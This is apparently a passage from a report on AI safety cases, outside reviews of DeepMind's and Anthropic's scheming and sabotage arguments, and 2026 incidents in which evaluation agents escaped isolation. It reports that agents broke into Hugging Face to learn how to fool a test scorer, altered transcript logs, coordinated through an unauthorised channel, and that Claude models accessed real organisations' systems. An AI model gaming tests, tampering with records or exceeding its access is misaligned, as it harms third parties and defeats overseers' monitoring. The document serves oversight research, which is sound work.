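Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked independently of the company.

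Each reviewer first read the case separately and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the logic, drew up its own model of the system, looked for ways severe harm could happen, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the case's conclusion is not justified. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will occur.

The first problem was that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers needed a definition to assess the claim, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

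The top-level claim was also broader than the argument supporting it. The diagram states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. Someone who saw only the diagram might reasonably think the claim covered misuse by criminals.

The paper did not include a model of the system either, so readers could not tell whether the claim was about the AI model alone or also about its tools, memory and monitors. This matters because the tests mainly examined the model alone, and the software around a model can supply information or abilities that the model lacks. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users.

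The period of validity was also vague. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. The case depends on models lacking abilities in planning and in understanding their situation, but developers are working to improve these abilities because customers find them useful.

### An analogy in place of evidence

The first branch depends heavily on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause severe harm.

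The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. The reviewers looked for both and found only a short paragraph with the analogy. The analogy works only if oversight has a good record with people, developers watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees, and AI systems resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight. The paper does not establish any of these conditions.

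The reviewers also offered two counterexamples, neither of which required exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because the reviewers put its cost at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas the case concerns deliberate harm, but this is a fairly weak objection to using them. If ordinary checks can miss a harmful change that nobody tried to hide, a deliberate one may not need much hiding.

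### What the tests supported

For each claim in the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
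| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The results are better evidence of how models perform on the tasks than of the abilities the tasks are meant to measure. For example, a model with situational awareness can still fail a test of it because it stops too early or uses its tools badly.

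Nine of the eleven awareness tests check essentially the same thing, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. If each failed test doubled the odds that the model lacks awareness, eleven independent failures would multiply those odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios like those in the red-team example. They thought the numbers would be too subjective, and the main dispute was about whether the tasks measure the right thing. Weighing evidence this way is part of Assurance 2.0, and two of its developers have written about it at length. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the discipline valuable but said that the outputs "were not directly useful".

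Google DeepMind also had no argument to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with some situational awareness might do this, so treating its failures as proof that it lacks awareness partly assumes the conclusion.

### Ten doubts that the developer already knew about

The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that its human comparison groups were small, that AI systems can act faster than people, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

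Phuong and colleagues nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that Google DeepMind had accepted the ten doubts as residual risks, but the paper does not estimate those risks or explain why they are acceptable. A defeater card would have listed these doubts as open, with no one named as having accepted them. The top-level claim is therefore unproven, although the reviewers did not show that it is false.

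Barrett's team could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to approve deployment or whether it was a research exercise. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms would be unfair if it was only research. The missing definition of severe harm would be a problem either way.

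Some of the reviewers' findings matter less than others. The reviewers recorded many departures from the rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence, but a case can break a notation's rules and still contain a good argument. One reviewer, Bloomfield, also helped develop Assurance 2.0, which builds on that notation. The undefined terms and the missing support for the oversight premise matter more because they would be faults in any notation.

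The reviewers called the case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They could criticise it in such detail only because Google DeepMind had published it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests, and METR sent follow-up questions.

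One of METR's methods was an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to the risk. Another was that Anthropic knew of no other essential information that METR had not seen. The checklist turns unstated assumptions into specific statements that employees can recognise as wrong, so METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers. A company could still lie in its answers.

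One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. METR asked how far training had influenced the models' written step-by-step reasoning, because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. After METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers could not have found this problem from the published text alone.

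METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It also wanted to interview staff who had not seen the checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of sabotage was very low and that each of the nine routes to sabotage added little to it. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not do this reliably on complex tasks, but METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, because Anthropic had fixed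 or answered many of the others.

### The Opus 4.6 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. For each claim, METR separately judged the quality of the reasoning and whether it agreed with the conclusion. The table shows the overall conclusion and the four general claims that support it.

| Anthropic's claim, in short | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
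| The risk of catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent aims | Sufficient | Agree |
| Tests found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
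| Limits on the model's abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

METR used "significant" for an issue that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

The third and fourth claims should be read together. "Tests found no evidence" is a statement about what happened, like "we tested the isolation", and METR had no reason to dispute it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model could have hidden its aims, which METR was uncertain about. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise some tests as artificial. It also knew that Anthropic's tests had missed minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on METR's own tasks, so they could have missed other misbehaviour too.

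METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But three of them had originally thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. These five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR worried might have pressured them.

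METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of a later Anthropic report, also discussed surveys. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model, so even a correct conclusion reached after release doesn't show that the original decision had enough support.

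### How METR reported redactions

METR checked the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also suggested a more accurate reason for another redaction, which Anthropic had attributed to public safety alone.

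Outside review gives the public some information about passages it can't read, but less about what developers tell reviewers privately. METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms because of information that never appeared in Anthropic's report. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

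Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and listed the removed issues in an appendix. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review, which covers the original report. That review is also more useful for judging Anthropic's argument before outsiders helped improve it.

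Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review but did not. METR reports that the only change was a vaguer description of one minor issue. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have known about it even if Anthropic had vetoed publication. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential information but not block a review.

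METR reached a more favourable conclusion than Barrett's team, which reviewed Google DeepMind's case, but they considered different questions. Barrett's team asked whether the argument justified its conclusion. METR also asked whether the conclusion was probably right, and could use its own knowledge of the models to decide. An expert can think a claim is true but the argument for it is weak. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that informed outsiders find the risk low, but it doesn't demonstrate that the risk is "very low".

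### A case that keeps its doubts open

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) returned to the Google DeepMind case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their fictional scenario, a company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. Its safety team tries to use Google DeepMind's safety case as a supplier's evidence, much as a manufacturer might use a chip's certificate.

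The supplier's evidence doesn't fit RobotCorp's case. Google DeepMind's claim covers internal use and assumes the company's own oversight. If "severe" means what the April reviewers took it to mean, the claim also concerns harm above roughly $1 billion, while RobotCorp wants to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. On that reading, a model could cause RobotCorp about a hundred times its acceptable loss without contradicting the claim.

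The team finds serious defeaters that it can't resolve, so it restricts the agent to product development and adds controls. It also asks the chief executive for approval to develop the controls further and gather evidence for a later decision, instead of approval to deploy.

The new safety case lists its open defeaters (unresolved challenges to its claims) in a table. Three concern timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the AI's abilities while the claim is in force, and faulty code in robots that customers already have. The team did not assess the residual risk, partly because it had no evidence yet that the new controls were adequate. These gaps would be good reason to refuse deployment, but they are acceptable in a case for funding further investigation.

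Decision-makers also have to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. When team members tried this, they found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. The trial was small and used no real evidence, so it shows that a safety case can be written this way, but not that the method leads to better decisions.

### Fallacies in older safety cases

Safety arguments for other kinds of systems can also be faulty. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease reported several kinds of fallacy in three real safety arguments. They combined these with fallacies from general logic to make a list for engineers with no training in logic. The fallacies include leaving out key evidence, generalising from too few cases, and treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

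Several criticisms of the Google DeepMind case would fit on such a list. Its use of the eleven awareness tests, for instance, looks like generalising from a narrow sample.

A list of the faults reviewers found doesn't show how many they missed. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a safety case, as is done to test red teams, and counting how many each review team finds. They should also count how often reviewers object to sound steps, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted fault.

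After one unstructured reading, the six reviewers in the April review had together noticed many of the problems that they later worked out in detail. How many each person found clearly depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that a company that wants a quick check might do well to have several experienced people separately spend a day reading the case before it pays for months of analysis.

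During the longer process, the reviewers also did not follow up on a few significant doubts, which they found when they went back to their first notes at the end. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The April reviewers followed her advice.

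AI researchers have made a related objection. Feakins and colleagues quote Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

They reply that these criticisms describe badly done safety cases. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", where the document is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They think a good case is a way to collect evidence while engineers can still change the design. They compare AI with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test flights didn't crash.

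This argument is persuasive about how to write a safety case but less convincing as a defence of the method. If every bad safety case is dismissed as poorly executed, no failure can count against the method. Defenders need a way to tell good cases from bad ones before an accident.

One possible answer is to have someone argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues proposed that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The counter-cases in the April review only have to show that the developer has not justified its conclusion. They seem a better use of a reviewer's time, since proving that a new AI model is dangerous can be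 as hard as proving that it is safe.

The Google DeepMind case gives Leveson's objection some support, though not quite in the expected way. The case itself raised half of the doubts on the reviewers' list, but those doubts did not change its conclusion, and it did not explain why they were tolerable. This could be confirmation bias, or it could be normal in a research paper that nobody meant to use for a deployment decision.

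The April reviewers suggest that a safety case supporting deployment should name the organisation as its author rather than individual employees. The organisation is responsible for the decision, and criticism is easier to give and accept when it isn't aimed at a colleague.

Reviewers have biases too. Someone who sets out to break an argument will nearly always find something wrong with it, and a long list of faults is weak evidence of how likely harm is. A reviewer who needs the developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften criticism. METR's separate ratings for reasoning and agreement help with the first problem, because the reviewer has to state whether the faults matter, but they don't address the reviewer's dependence on the developer for access.

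### Embedded assessment

One proposed solution to limited access is embedded assessment, in which outside assessors work inside the company for an extended period. They can inspect records and systems and talk to employees instead of waiting for the company to send documents.

More access would have quickly resolved some of the problems in the April review. An assessor inside Google DeepMind could have asked who used the safety case, which teams had access to the model and how oversight worked. But reviewers needed no inside access to see that "severe harm" had no definition or that the top-level claim was too broad. A developer can fix faults like these before an outside review.

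The case for embedding assessors is stronger where a company may be wrong about its own work. Anthropic corrected its answer about training because METR asked a follow-up question, and an assessor who was there every day could ask many more. An embedded assessor could also compare the shared services running on the imaginary developer's cluster with their design documents.

At the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors must be able to rule out deception. An embedded assessor would not automatically be able to do so, because the company may still decide which systems the assessor can open and which employees are available.

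Assessors who spend months beside a team may also come to share its assumptions, including those they are supposed to question. A company could reduce this risk by changing assessors regularly, or by having a second group that has never worked there read the assessors' report.

Access also doesn't settle what assessors may tell the public. An embedded assessor will learn a great deal from talking to employees, but Apollo Research needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish that kind of information. The right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, because it tells readers that the assessor learned something relevant, even if they can't find out what it was.

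## Case reports: security and safety properties that were stated and then failed

Reviewers usually have to judge a safety case before anyone knows whether its conclusion is true. After an accident or breach, investigators know that at least one claim was false and can search the documents to find out which. They need to establish what people had claimed, what evidence they had, whether anyone had written down the gap between the two, and how the record changed afterwards.

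### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*, the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

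In October 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, published the independent review he had led, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to look hard for hazards, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

A long service record is weaker evidence than it seems. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, 30 years without a dangerous failure would by itself give only about an even chance of another 30. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts Haddon-Cave's similar argument that an analysis of past incidents alone could have made the space shuttle Challenger look safe the day before it exploded in 1986, or Piper Alpha look safe the day before its 1988 fire.

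The Nimrod's safety case recorded that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company did not make this plain to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The labels were accurate, but an official who saw only the conclusion would have missed them. One sentence on the cover giving the two percentages would have made the case much harder to accept.

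The safety case also missed the key dangers and contained many errors of fact and analysis, so counting the open hazards would not have been enough. Some hazards marked as closed may therefore have been dangerous too. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in its own processes during the safety review of 2001 to 2004. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", but the ministry rejected the idea. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles for Risk Cases, which include keeping them succinct and writing them in-house.

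### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack without the safeguards used in its commercial products. Agents built on two of the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI describes the evaluation environment as isolated by design from its internal infrastructure and from the public internet. The report cites no earlier public document containing this claim. One of the report's headings still describes such evaluations as "conducted in a secure environment".

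The evidence for the claim is also hard to find. OpenAI describes the controls and says they reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It mentions existing security tests and red-teaming but gives no results from before the incident.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
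| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared service | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
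| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Stopped the evaluation, and found evidence on 20 July that linked its agents to the break-in |

The late May observation was a counterexample to any claim that agents in the research environment could not reach the internet. Nobody seems to have recorded it against that claim, so each later sign looked like a separate problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance in early July. If the people on call had read a defeater card that named the claim in doubt, they could have connected the May observation with the June alert.

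The assumption that failed was the one the imaginary developer had not tested. Agents got out through a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet, and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. The repairs fixed particular flaws, but the general claim about the service remained an assumption.

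In the summary of its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals *should* have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says they *could* have. The summary is slightly blunter because *should* implies that the response was inadequate, not just that a better one was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) went further and reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

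### How the account changed

Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. By August it had concluded that the main cause was an internal research model it had never intended to release.

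OpenAI also updated its first account to say that Astra, its next model, was not involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists this among several corrections. In the technical report, OpenAI adds that a different model from Astra's family took part in separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would probably have judged that family of models too favourably.

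Dubach argues that silently changing the claims would be a failure of public reporting, but that open corrections such as these are not. A dated correction shows what each organisation knew and when. This matters for assurance cases because a reader who relied on the July version needs to know which conclusions to revisit.

### The outside investigation

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

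The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass their test, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning, so they were right to say only that it "seemed" to be behind the attack.

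The two accounts also differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside team found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the alterations it found were small, obvious experiments, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. The findings would be compatible if OpenAI's monitors used a different record from the one the team read. However, the team believed it had the real transcripts, and neither document establishes whether the records differed.

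Another discrepancy concerns the test itself, ExploitGym, in which agents were supposed to attack each target through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the targets, yet OpenAI found only 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. The estimate may be too high, or agents may have produced some correct answers by another route. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not check whether agents had used the specified weakness. If some did not, the scores would overstate the skill that the test was meant to measure.

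The investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

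More access to data made the report more accurate. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, during which the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later invited the team back twice and supplied another set of about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first. Each visit led to substantial revisions.

The team also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The team found no specific case of these agents lying to them, but could not rule it out.

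The outside team's work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, and the team had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. The work therefore can't be used to confirm OpenAI's explanation of why its controls failed.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises run with the testing company Irregular.

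Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, and this property failed. Anthropic's post cites no earlier public claim about these environments.

A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, and neither knew. Each could have checked every connection before the exercises began, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. In the imaginary developer's assurance case, this would violate the second sub-claim, that operators have configured every machine as designed.

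Nobody had recorded the gap, although evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files since April. On 23 July staff began a review of 141,006 runs. They found possible internet access that day, stopped all hacking evaluations, and identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one company's production data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

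Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour mainly to their false belief that they were in a simulation, but its detailed account supports this less well than its summary does. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and kept going. Anthropic says in its summary that models which did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but in the detailed account it reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

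Anthropic is more cautious about claiming that newer models behave better. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic calls this pattern "consistent with" improvement and says it would need more tests to be confident. That caution is justified, because if only one of the three models stopped and chance determined which, it would be the newest a third of the time.

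By contrast, Anthropic states without qualification that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but its post describes no experiment that shows this. The company was discussing an independent review with METR, including access to all the transcripts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary it marks as AI-generated, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training and to organisational changes.

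### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI had tightened its controls by September, when an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The agent's task was to find information about a person using an offline copy of the web.

This time OpenAI had written down the assumption that failed. Its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The quoted passage gives no evidence for either assumption.

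The first assumption was false. The second held in this instance. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert. But the quoted passage does not mention stopping the run, and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI says the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all, and staff eventually ended it by hand.

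That confusion suggests a weakness in the procedure as well as the software. If the reviewer expected the system to stop any run that needed stopping, a run still going would have looked as if someone had decided to allow it. A drill in which the automatic stop is made to fail would test whether staff know what to do.

OpenAI abandoned the training of that model, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming.

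After the September incident, OpenAI could name the failed assumption within days. Its report on the July break-in took more than a month and does not state what a safety case had assumed. The September incident was much smaller, so the difference in speed is only weak evidence for writing assumptions down. Writing them down can help because investigators can then compare the event with a list instead of reconstructing what people had believed.

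### What the accounts treat as settled

The three developers' accounts and the outside investigation express different degrees of certainty about different findings.

| Account | Stated as established | Inferred, or based on early experiments | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories | Product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | How working practices affected the company's response |
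| Wijk and colleagues | Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer | Whether subtler alterations escaped notice, and why many runs ended together on 12 July |
| Anthropic | Six runs led to access to three organisations | A clearer instruction about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet | Whether newer models are more likely to stop |
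| OpenAI, on 20 September, as quoted by Business Standard | The agent reached an outside chatbot, and the automatic stop failed | The cause was a gap in the network restrictions | Whether the repair had closed the gap |

The outside team's account is the easiest to use because the team usually distinguishes what it found, what it believes and what "OpenAI stated". A reader can tell, for example, that the team counted the messages itself but relied on OpenAI for the claim that the research model was not meant for release.

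The developers are most confident about events inside their own systems, which is reasonable, but they are sometimes too confident about what would have happened under other conditions. OpenAI claims in one heading that product safeguards "would have detected" the incident, but the text beneath it refers to preliminary experiments. The replay of the July incident is the same kind of evidence.

### How much a few cases can show

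A single case, like EUCLEAK, is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. A case can also show which assumption failed, and this differed across the AI cases. In OpenAI's July case it was the security of a shared service, in Anthropic's case it was the configuration, and in OpenAI's September case it was both the network restrictions and the automatic stop.

Cases say very little about frequency. Suppose that *N* incidents happen, developers notice a share *d* of them, and they publish a share *r* of those. The public then learns of

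*N* × *d* × *r*

incidents. Three published incidents would suggest a total of about four if both shares were 90%, but 75 if both were 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows either share, and the companies themselves can't know how many incidents they have failed to notice.

The recent record gives reason to doubt that AI developers detect and disclose a high share of incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and until then it had counted no such incidents of its own. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which had received about 20 edits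 in the previous decade.

By Anthropic's figures, Claude got into somebody else's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so they are not independent, and the review may have missed others. The rate does not measure how often isolation failed, because isolation had already failed on any machine with an open connection, whether or not Claude used it.

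The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is real. The disclosures also can't be used to rank the companies, because companies that search and publish more will report more incidents.

OpenAI's timeline is also shaped by hindsight, because it lists the alerts that came before the break-in but not how many similar alerts in the same weeks turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the on-call staff's decision on 27 June is easier to understand. This defence is much weaker for 5 July, when responders had evidence that someone had administrator control of a shared service.

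Finding the failed assumption does not explain why it failed or show whether the repair will work. METR has proposed that independent investigators trace such behaviour back to training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

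## What laws and official guidance require developers to disclose

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves how much to publish about risks, test results and incidents. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on such disclosure, and Britain and the US federal government have issued voluntary guidance. Most of these rules concern what a developer has found or done, and few require it to say which properties it has not shown its system to have.

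### The EU: a report on why the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It adds duties when a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act describes these extra duties only broadly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can meet them.

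The Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. For a developer that does sign, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory writes two documents. The first is a framework that describes how the signatory assesses and reduces risk in general. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days. The second is a Model Report about one model. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the AI Office must receive this report before the model goes on the market.

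The Model Report is the closest thing in any of these laws to a safety case. According to the law firm Kennedys, the developer must be able to demonstrate why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report also covers the results of relevant evaluations, the mitigations and their limitations, and the work of independent evaluators. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the framework must describe and justify them.

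The Code has no heading for unproven properties, but several of its requirements call for similar disclosures. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. When it forecasts how soon its models will reach a higher tier of risk, it must include "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". If the imaginary developer had signed the Code and relied on cluster C to contain a systemic risk, the cluster's untested shared services would be a limitation of the isolation, and on a fair reading the developer would have to tell the AI Office about them.

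Two further requirements address problems critics found in companies' existing frameworks. Developers must include a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also assess their framework at least once a year, and sooner after certain incidents or near misses, and record any cases in which they did not follow it, with reasons. That record could be very informative, but the measure that gives the AI Office access mentions only the framework and its updates.

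The public sees less than the AI Office does, and typically gets a summary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

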